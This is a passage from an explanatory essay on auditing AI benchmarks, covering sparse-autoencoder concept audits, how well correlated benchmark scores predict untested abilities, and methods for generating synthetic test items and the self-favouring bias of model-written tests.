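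f = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction of x = Vf + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, V and d so that the reconstruction is close to x while few of the numbers in f, typically under 1%, are above zero. Because so few are above zero at once, each position in f tends to stand for one recognizable thing, called a feature or concept.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another active on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress". The autoencoder does not name its features, so another language model reads passages that activate each one and writes a label. An autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. It learns them from a large body of text rather than from the benchmark, so they can include concepts that the benchmark does not cover.

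### How the Competency Gaps method works

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these concepts to audit benchmarks. They run the items through a model and record how strongly each item activates each concept, averaged over the item's tokens so that long items do not count for more. They then calculate

coverage of a concept = its total activation over all items ÷ the average total for all concepts

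A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark. For a suite of benchmarks, they average a concept's coverage over all of them. They call the concept missing if the result is below a threshold printed as e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. (Programmers write 0.00001 as 1e-5, so the paper may mean that much lower value.)

A second formula measures how well the model does on items that involve the concept. If s is an item's activation of the concept and m is the model's score on the item, from 0 to 1, then

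performance on a concept = (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ)/(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose a dictionary has only three concepts and a benchmark has three items:

| | Lookup | Join | Update | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in item 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation in item 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation in item 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation | 10 | 5 | 0 | |
| Coverage | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
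| Performance | 0.9 | 0.2 | Undefined | |

The average total is 5, so the coverage of lookups is 10/5 = 2. Performance on joins is (0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 4 × 0)/5 = 0.2. Updates are missing, and the method can detect this because "update" was in the dictionary before anyone looked at the items.

Coverage here measures proportions, not numbers of items. A benchmark with 100 times as many items in the same mix would get the same three coverage scores, so the scores don't show whether a category is well tested or has only a few items.

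### What the method found

Bohacek and colleagues used the concepts of Llama 3.1 8B to analyse ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. They found 314 concepts, about 1%, missing from all ten. Several concerned how an assistant talks about itself, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", and others concerned law and regulation. Discussion of English Premier League football, especially Manchester teams, was among the concepts with the highest coverage.

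Individual benchmarks missed far more. All but one, a test of factual accuracy called Vectara, lacked at least 30% of the concepts. AGI Eval, which the researchers class as a reasoning benchmark, lacked a concept labelled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

The most convincing results are ones people can check by other means. Using Qwen3-4B, Bohacek and colleagues found that compilation and computer security were among the most underrepresented concepts in SWE-bench. None of the benchmark's 12 projects is a compiler or a security project. In MMLU, they noticed that the concepts "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" almost never occurred together. They then searched the questions by keyword, reviewed them by hand, and found none about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The same procedure showed that there were no questions about the Arab Spring.

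### Does a missing concept mean a gap?

Most of the concepts a benchmark lacks have nothing to do with its purpose. For example, Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, lacked a concept for code comments when it was checked against another model's concepts. Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which of Llama's concepts were relevant to each benchmark. The share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning, to 34.5% for Vectara. Any of the benchmarks could therefore lack 30% of the concepts and still have every relevant one.

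The relevance judgments have limits too. Gemini counted a concept as relevant if activating it would plausibly help or hurt accuracy, which is different from whether the concept belongs to the target domain. The share of concepts judged relevant also depends on the dictionary. Gemini judged 30.7% of Llama's concepts relevant to Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but 53.1% of those from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model.

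#### Labels that do not match the items

When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a DeepSeek model, one of the concepts reported missing from all ten benchmarks was labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". But one of the ten is MATH, and EvalTree had found a group of trigonometry problems in it.

A wrong label could explain this. Kim and colleagues point out that there are no correct labels to check against, that language models both write and grade the labels, and that different models often give contradictory labels for the same feature. An autoencoder may also split one subject arbitrarily between two features, so one is inactive on problems its label seems to describe.

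Another possible cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words beginning with S that fails on some of those words because other features have absorbed them. Similarly, a trigonometry feature could stay inactive on trigonometry problems if more specific features activate on them instead.

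#### Concepts the model lacks

If a model has never learned a concept, the dictionary cannot contain it. A recent addition to SQL, for example, could be missing from the benchmark, the model and the audit report. The five models in the study are fairly small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, so they probably lack some specialist concepts that larger models have.

#### Would another run give the same list?

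Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in each benchmark. The scores varied little, with standard deviations of 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. This shows that the scores do not depend on a few items, but it is a weak test of the list of missing concepts, because a concept that no item activates will have zero coverage no matter which items are dropped.

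A harder test is to change the autoencoder. Bohacek and colleagues compared results from Llama's and Gemma's concepts and found similar themes, but individual concepts did not match one to one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features. Auditors should therefore trust a theme that appears with several autoencoders more than any single missing concept.

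#### Weak concepts or hard items?

A model may score low on a concept because it handles the concept badly, or only because the concept tends to appear in hard items. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that they do not control for difficulty. They call a concept a model gap if its performance score is below the same tiny threshold, so the model must fail virtually every item that activates the concept. More than 8,000 of Llama's concepts met this condition, perhaps in many cases because very few items activated them.

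Qwen3-4B had scored low on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so they followed up by giving it a logic problem about two people. It answered correctly in eight of ten runs when the people had no names, and in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also had no version with English names, so it cannot show whether the problem was foreign names or names in general.

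### How do the methods compare with a human-made taxonomy?

| | Taxonomy written by people | EvalTree and ErrorMap | Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Experts' time | Roughly one model call per item or failure | Reviewing thousands of concepts |
| Categories | Definitions that people can discuss and correct | Readable phrases based on the benchmark's contents | Very detailed, but with unreliable labels |
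| Can it reveal an empty category? | Yes, if the category is on the list | No | Yes, if the model has the concept |
| Main blind spot | Whatever the writers did not think of | Whatever the benchmark lacks | Whatever the model or its autoencoder lacks |

Once someone has trained an autoencoder, using it as Competency Gaps does adds only a few percent to the computation needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model. Reviewing the results takes much longer than computing them. According to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect features by hand typically examine only about a hundred.

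It makes most sense to treat the concept list as a set of possible gaps to check, as Bohacek and colleagues did with MMLU. If the database company found a missing concept labelled "SQL update statements", a keyword search of its reference queries would confirm the gap within seconds.

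## If abilities are correlated, do coverage gaps still mislead?

If models that write good lookups nearly always write good updates, the database company can test lookups and not worry about the missing category. A defender of narrow benchmarks could turn this into a general argument:

1. Models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others.
2. One or a few underlying abilities therefore account for most of the differences between models.
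3. So a benchmark that covers only some kinds of task will still rank models correctly.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. The third is true of only some comparisons, and many users need to know more than a ranking.

### How closely are scores related?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Ninety-six model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort) had results on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was only a little lower for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) than for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

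Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain such correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applied it to 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, using results from 4,395 open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied it to sets of well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation.

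| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 groups of questions | 72% of the variation the tests share |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
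| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The highest figure comes from the smallest study, and the lowest from one that filled in many missing scores. All five studies found one dominant factor, but they disagree more about what other factors exist. *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies found one, two or three factors, and attributes this partly to changes in which models they included.

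The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this regularity to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, so users can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory but rates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single items. Epoch AI reports that a model's position on this scale predicts its scores on the individual benchmarks very well.

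### What does a correlation of 0.9 leave uncertain?

Suppose that scores on updates have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on the company's benchmark, which is higher than the averages above. Suppose also that both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. The benchmark then explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in update scores. The standard deviation of the prediction errors is

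15 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 6.5 points

That makes the 95% interval about plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the benchmark predicts that a model will get 70% of updates right, the true figure could be from 57% to 83%. A company that needs at least 75% cannot tell whether the model is good enough.

The ranking is also less certain than the correlation suggests. Model X led Model Y by 4 points on the benchmark, but if the errors follow a bell curve, there is still a 35% chance that Y is better at updates. With a 20-point lead, the chance would be only 3%. But a correlation of 0.9 would make the original example, in which X trailed Y by 40 points on updates, almost impossible. Reversals that large are plausible only if the correlation is weaker or updates are unusual.

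Real predictions are about as precise as this one. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from models' average on the other 11. For four "economic" benchmarks, which test professional work or multi-step tool use, the average explained 77% of the variation. The typical error was 0.474 standard deviations. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval would extend about 14 points either side of the prediction. Using three factors instead of one average would reduce this only to about 13 points.

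#### A high rank and a low level

A model can rank first and still be inadequate for the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. They were also the top two models on the ECI when GPT-6 Astra came out, so the ECI ranking had the correct leaders. Their successors also topped the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees.

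The gap is larger on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed a record 15.8% of projects to a standard a client would accept, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. A client choosing between the two would want Claude Fable 5, but could not rely on it for most projects.

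### Why is it harder to rank close rivals?

Correlations are high partly because studies compare very different models. The open models that Kearns analysed range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Similarly, release date explains about half the variation in the main factor in Zhu's data. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

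A buyer usually chooses among a few recent models of similar strength. Suppose the benchmark scores of the models on the company's shortlist have a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, and the prediction errors are as large as before. The correlation between the benchmark and updates then drops from 0.9 to 0.57 among those models, even though the tasks are the same.

The order of leading models depends on the kind of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on a version of the index limited to software engineering. These gaps are small, but they fit a longer pattern described in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering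 than their general scores would predict.

### Do the correlations extend to untested tasks?

Nobody can calculate a correlation with an empty category. The company can know that scores on updates have a correlation of 0.9 with benchmark scores only if someone has already tested many models on updates. Otherwise it has to assume that updates are related to lookups in the same way that the tested tasks are related to one another.

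Scores on some tasks are only weakly correlated. Kearns found correlations ranging from 0.11, between questions about sports and puzzles about who is lying, to 0.93, between two groups of questions that both involve recalling details from a list. Kearns also predicted the best models' scores on each group of questions from scores on the other 18. Compared with predictions from model size alone, this cut the squared error by 93% for questions about a table of penguins, but by only 16% for counting objects. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, found that strength did not carry over between mathematics, commonsense reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to.

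Zhu's predictions of economic benchmarks are a favourable case, because the 11 benchmarks used to predict each one included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not test how well the academic benchmarks alone would predict all four, which would be closer to the problem of an empty category.

#### Why are abilities correlated at all?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlation. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but performance on untested tasks would differ, because in a contingent world developers may not train for tasks that nobody measures.

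Epoch AI's own evidence slightly favours the contingent explanation. After the general component, Epoch AI found a smaller one it called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Claude models scored highest, which matches what their developer, Anthropic, was thought to be prioritizing. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not consider it very strong evidence.

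#### Training for the benchmark

Developers may also train models on material that resembles popular benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT. Suppose such training raises every model's score on lookups and joins by 10 points but doesn't change its score on updates. The correlation stays at 0.9, but update scores predicted from the pattern in older models are 9 points too high. If the boost instead varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and is unrelated to their ability, the correlation falls to about 0.75.

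There is little direct evidence of how far this has gone. Training experiments by Kordi and colleagues showed that gains do not always spread, but the high correlations in Zhu's 2026 data suggest that targeted training has not made the tested benchmarks unrelated. Zhu also cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks with suspected contamination left its ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

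### Humanity's First Exam

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, comes fairly close. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

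The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this score.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure, 86%, is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. It is still more informative than the 97% for someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

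The stricter score hardly changes the ranking, as the objection would predict. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places. But the differences between models grow a lot:

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first two models also topped the ECI, yet they are 19 points apart here. Refusals and answers cut off by length limits explain only about 3 points of that difference.

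#### Visual perception

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The high correlations in Zhu's study provide little reassurance about this weakness. Too few models had results on the leaderboard's only benchmark with images, so Zhu left it out of the main analysis.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much reasoning models did before answering. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Because they changed one setting on the same model, this result is better evidence than a correlation would be that the two abilities can change separately.

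How well people do a task is a poor guide to how well a model will do it. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models often failed to count objects or read text in pictures. An employer who sees a model solve hard logic problems may wrongly assume that it can count the boxes in a photograph.

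#### Questions chosen because models failed

These results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared examples of AI mistakes and kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel got it wrong at least once. Also, 58% of the final questions include an image, which raises the share of visual errors. The results also do not show that models are less consistent than people. Individual human testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions in each family right, but nobody measured whether they would succeed 16 times in a row.

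The selection matters less for comparisons between models, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark built differently, also found consistent weaknesses in vision. Its 2,876 visual questions were confirmed to be answerable by people, without regard to how models performed on them.

### When is a narrow benchmark enough?

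The objection holds when the models being ranked are far apart in strength and the tasks are similar to the tested ones. The company could safely drop a model that trails by 20 points without writing any update queries, and a researcher could follow general progress over several years with an incomplete set of benchmarks. For the same reason, ten well-chosen spreadsheet tasks could predict much of the variation in scores on hundreds.

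Even if abilities are correlated, coverage gaps can still mislead when the leading models perform similarly, when the user needs a minimum level of performance, or when the missing tasks differ in kind from the tested ones, as image questions differ from text questions. Correlation is an especially weak reason to dismiss gaps in safety testing. Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between four safety benchmarks' rankings of the same models. A regulator also needs to know how often a model fails, not just whether it fails less often than its rivals.

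A small direct test is often as informative as a strong correlation. With about 59 update queries, the company could measure a model's success rate on updates to within 13 percentage points, even if that rate is near 50%, where estimates are least precise. That is as precise as a prediction from a correlation of 0.9, and it doesn't require assuming that updates resemble the tasks already tested.

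## Can synthetic items fill the gaps?

Synthetic items are test items that a model or a program wrote, wholly or partly. The database company could write 59 update queries by hand, but measuring the success rate on updates to within 5 percentage points could take about 385, and each of the other empty categories would need as many. A language model can write that many in a few hours.

They are cheap to produce. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, describe agents that build software engineering items, each with a working test environment, in 36 minutes and for $0.79 on average. But they add that someone still has to check whether an item is valid, beyond whether it runs. Much of the work therefore lies in checking the items. Filling a gap takes six steps:

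1. Choose an empty or thin category and decide how many items it needs.
2. Generate more items than that, since some will fail the checks.
3. Check every answer. For an update, this means confirming that the reference query runs and that it does what the request asks.
4. Check that each item belongs in the category. A model that is asked for an update may write a lookup.
5. Measure the items' difficulty by having several models attempt them.
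6. Add the items to the benchmark, marked as synthetic, and report their results separately.

Reporting synthetic results separately matters because synthetic items may differ from real ones in ways the checks miss. Suppose models score 20 points higher on synthetic updates than on real ones. Since updates make up 30% of the company's work, every model's target score would be 6 points too high. Users could allow for this error only if they could see the synthetic results separately.

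### Filling missing kinds of task

At ByteDance, Wang and colleagues followed their audit of Spider and BIRD by generating a dataset called SQL-Synth, which includes the test items that exposed weaknesses in JSON functions and UNION. They began with combinations of categories from their taxonomy, such as a data change that uses an UPDATE statement, a WHERE clause and a string function. One category from each of the four dimensions gives 14 × 5 × 14 × 9 = 8,820 combinations, and rules remove the ones that make no sense. The rest of the process has four stages:

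- **Databases:** A language model takes a table from WikiSQL, an older dataset, invents a business that might use it, and designs a database of several linked tables. Because the first drafts were often too simple, the model then adds columns and links.
- **Seed items:** For each combination, the program looks for a matching example in Spider. If there is none, a model adapts the most similar Spider examples to one of the new databases.
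- **Expansion:** For each seed, the program picks 50 databases and has a model write new items for them in two ways. In one, the model writes the query first and then a question to match. In the other, it writes the question first.
- **Checks:** One check runs every query and removes those that fail. Another removes items whose question and query differ in meaning.

The program that generated SQL-Synth produced 114,029 training items in addition to the 8,601 test items. SQL-Synth covers every category only because the program started from a list of categories and wrote items for each. Its full coverage shows that the program worked, but not that the taxonomy matches what users need. Some categories probably still have few items.

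The items are also fairly simple. The average test query uses 1.45 tables, and the test set contains only 55 subqueries (queries inside other queries). Their simplicity may help explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so much better on SQL-Synth than on LiveSQLBench.

#### Why write items in two ways?

Wang and colleagues tested their two methods of writing items by removing each in turn. Without the question-first method, a sample of 2,000 items had 27% fewer clusters of items with similar meanings and a 25% less varied vocabulary. Without the query-first method, the requests were more realistic and the queries more efficient, but the queries often failed to answer the questions properly.

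The second result depends on ratings by GPT-4o, as does the claim that SQL-Synth is generally better in quality than Spider, which people wrote. GPT-4o rated 2,000 items from each dataset. These ratings are weak evidence, because a model may judge machine-written text differently from human writing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that model judges performed substantially differently on synthetic solutions than on real students' mathematical reasoning.

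#### An engineering benchmark with 1,155 categories

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a whole profession. It combined 55 subdomains of engineering with seven kinds of task, such as calculation and troubleshooting, and three levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Mini wrote 50 items with answers for each of the 1,155 combinations, for a total of 57,750. Because every combination has the same number of items, common kinds of question can't dominate the average.

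The test portion has 5,343 items, fewer than five per combination. It is large enough to compare models on troubleshooting in general, but not on graduate-level troubleshooting of corrosion. Naser and colleagues also acknowledge that their list omits biomedical and nuclear engineering, and that they did not sample subdomains systematically.

The difficulty labels were unreliable. The generator wrote items at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, with professional meant to be the hardest, but the seven models tested did better on the professional items than on the graduate ones. GPT-5's average score fell by only 0.06 points on a five-point scale between the easiest level and the hardest. Evidently, the difficulty of a generated item has to be measured even when the generator was asked for a specific level.

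### Filling missing levels of difficulty

BenchFill, the rewriting method of Sun and colleagues, measures difficulty as it goes. It aims for the middle of a gap, where one new item shrinks the gap most. If no item has a difficulty between 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the target is 0.55. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks the four items whose difficulty is closest to the target.
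2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them in four ways. Its prompt includes the target and up to 16 items of similar difficulty as a guide.
3. GPT-5.4 checks the answers, and the program discards items with wrong ones.
4. The 12 models that provided the original difficulty estimates attempt the remaining items, and the program estimates the new items' difficulty from the results.

The new items join the pool, so the next round can start from items closer to the target. The search stops when an item comes within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three human experts then check the chosen item.

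In one original problem, six black rooks are on an 8 × 8 chessboard, and the solver must find how many white rooks can be added if rooks may attack only the opposite colour. Its difficulty was 0.864, below the target of 0.885. The new version has seven black rooks on a 9 × 9 board and an estimated difficulty of 0.886.

Sun and colleagues filled three gaps in each of eight benchmarks and measured the combined length of each benchmark's three largest gaps before and after.

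| Method | Average reduction in the three largest gaps | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting random items, without feedback | 17.5% | 0.048 |
| BenchFill | 32.7% | 0.005 |
| Ideal placement of three items | 35.1% | |

Even ideal placement falls short of 50%, because other gaps become the largest once the original ones are halved. The simpler method in the first row produced as many candidates as BenchFill, so the improvement came from the choice of starting items and the feedback. The human experts accepted all 24 of BenchFill's final items without changes.

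In Sun and colleagues' training experiments, one BenchFill problem per gap was enough to reveal progress that the original AIME benchmarks did not show, but one problem from the simpler method was never enough.

The average distance of 0.005 is probably an underestimate. All difficulty estimates contain some error, and choosing the closest of up to 128 candidates favours items whose errors moved their estimates towards the target. Their true difficulties are likely to be further away, though perhaps still well inside the gap.

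Rewriting also produces items that closely resemble existing ones. Sun and colleagues released a version of AMC23 with 80 problems instead of 40. A model that solves one problem may well solve the rewritten version with the same method, so these 80 problems provide less information than 80 unrelated ones. A confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

BenchFill cannot fill an empty category. It could make the database company's joins easier or harder, but it would not turn them into updates. SQL-Synth can produce updates, but it rates their complexity by adding up points for their features and does not test how hard models find them. A company that lacked hard updates would need to generate some updates first and then rewrite them to be harder.

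### Searching for topics where models fail

With SQL-Synth and BenchFill, someone has to identify the gap before a model can fill it. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) instead has GPT-4 search for topics where existing benchmarks give a misleading picture of models. Within a broad subject such as history, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each. Another model answers them, and GPT-4 uses the other model's accuracy on each topic to propose harder topics in the next round. The program avoids trivia by dropping topics whose Wikipedia page has fewer than 500,000 views.

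After eight rounds, the program tests all the models and selects the topic with the best combination of three properties. The questions should be hard for even the best model, spread the models' scores apart, and rank the models in a new way. To measure the last property, Li and colleagues predict each model's accuracy from its results on older tests, then calculate

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy

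GPT-4 can write questions harder than it could answer unaided because it has help that the tested models do not get. It reads a relevant Wikipedia article when writing history questions and writes Python code to compute the answers to mathematics questions. Human reviewers found errors in 5% of the items, which is about the top of the range for human-written datasets.

The best model got 10% of the questions wrong on existing history tests and 44% wrong on AutoBencher's. The new tests also ranked models differently, with rank correlations 27% lower than for human-made tests. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

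AutoBencher searched for hard topics with surprising results, so these findings do not show that Gemini Pro was bad at economics or how often models fail in ordinary use. It is not designed to cover a subject evenly, though Li and colleagues suggest coverage as a future goal. At about $15 a run, it is a cheap way to find possible gaps, which an auditor could then test with items chosen more evenly.

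### Are generated items easier than human ones?

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) made the most direct comparison of synthetic and human-written items in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests carefully written by people. CondaQA tests whether models understand negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage.

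Getting valid questions took several rounds of work. GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions written for human workers, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts, generated eight questions per passage and filtered them for faults. Of the resulting questions, 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP followed the original guidelines. The final DROP prompt had produced no faulty questions in a trial of 16, so a clean result in a small trial is weak evidence that a prompt is reliable.

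Gill and colleagues also generated edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model notices the difference. For example, one passage says that a fire destroyed all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and an edited version says that the fire destroyed the guitar too. A model that understands the passage should change its answer about whether he could still play the guitar.

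Researchers in language processing generally preferred the generated edits to the human ones because they followed the guidelines better. But models scored lower on the human edits, and their rankings differed between the two sets. The differences were greatest when a model had to answer every version of a question correctly. A reviewer who checked only whether the items were valid would have approved the generated edits and missed both problems.

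Zora Wang and colleagues report a similar problem in agent benchmarks, where many synthesized tasks are simple. They recommend that benchmark makers aim for realistic, complex tasks as well as broad coverage.

Generated items do not have to be easy. Gill and colleagues used a model from 2024 and deliberately did not select items that models got wrong. AutoBencher did select such items, and they were harder than human-written ones. BenchFill produced items at almost any target difficulty. But the hardest items may be hard for the wrong reasons, such as awkward wording or a wrong answer key. Gill and colleagues warn that selecting for difficulty can produce unnatural text and needs a lot of human review.

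### Do generated tests favour the model that wrote them?

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote a translation test and scored all three models' translations. The models translated into English from four languages with relatively little text online, including Bemba and Aymara. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
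|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on the test it generated, so a buyer who used any one of these tests would have chosen the model that generated it. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two, a difference of 0.55. The differences for GPT-4.1 and Gemini were 0.29 and 0.26.

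Some of this bias came from the scoring and some from the texts. When an independent program scored the translations, the differences fell to 0.09 for Claude, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Gemini. Models tend to repeat their own phrases in languages where they perform less well. For example, 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. Each model also seems to translate its own habitual phrasing better than other models do. Keeping only the most varied texts reduced the bias.

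The bias was much smaller when the models wrote the texts in English. In a separate test of open-ended requests in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still had a bias of about 0.2 in its own favour. The three models also ranked three weaker open models in largely the same order. A generated test is therefore most likely to mislead when it compares the model that wrote it with close rivals, particularly in a less common language.

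#### When the answer key is wrong

In mathematics and database queries, errors in the answer key can also bias scores toward the model that wrote it. Suppose Model X writes 100 update items and gets ten of the reference answers wrong. A rival that solves all 100 correctly would score 90%, while X would score 100% if it repeated its ten mistakes and solved the rest.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this accounts for most of the bias in such tests. They had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models on the same test. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own test than on a human-written one in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. If the average score is 60%, a difference of 0.103 equals about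 6 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much each of three causes contributed:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions that suit the model | 18% | 11% |
| Familiar wording | 15% | 9% |

The estimated effect of question choice is less certain because it relied on another model, o3-mini, instead of human annotators. But the main result suggests that checking the answer key would remove most of the bias.

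Running a query is only part of that check. For "How many employees are there in each department?", a model might write a query that counts an employee twice if they work on two projects. The query would run without an error and return a believable table. SQL-Synth also checks meaning, which might catch this mistake, but Wang and colleagues do not report a human review of the answers.

Experts have not reviewed ERI's reference answers either. Naser and colleagues argue that wrong answers would affect all models equally, but Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that such errors favour models that make the same mistakes. GPT-5 Mini wrote ERI's items and answers, and GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. Naser and colleagues say that the generator, the tested models and the three judges have no training pipeline in common, but GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5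 and one of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, come from OpenAI.

The judge from OpenAI probably doesn't explain GPT-5's lead, because all three judges produced much the same ranking. The reference answers might explain it, or GPT-5 may simply have been the best of the seven models at engineering. Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% of the answers contain made-up facts, based on how often the leading models scored poorly. This method would miss any mistake that those models share with GPT-5 Mini.

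#### Using several generators

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by combining several models. The models pool their ideas for topics, rephrase one another's questions, and compare their answers before choosing the correct one. The program takes more items from the models whose tests agree best with the combined results. This method brought the bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It would not correct a mistake that all the models make, because their agreement would look like confirmation.

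A company choosing between two models can take a simpler precaution by having neither of them write or score the items. Using models from other developers is safer still, since models from the same developer may share tendencies.

### Why training items need a different source

Generated items can also fill gaps in training data. Gill and colleagues point out that imperfect synthetic data may still improve a model but is unacceptable in a benchmark. A few wrong answers among 100,000 training items may do little harm, whereas one wrong answer in a test category with few items can noticeably change a score.

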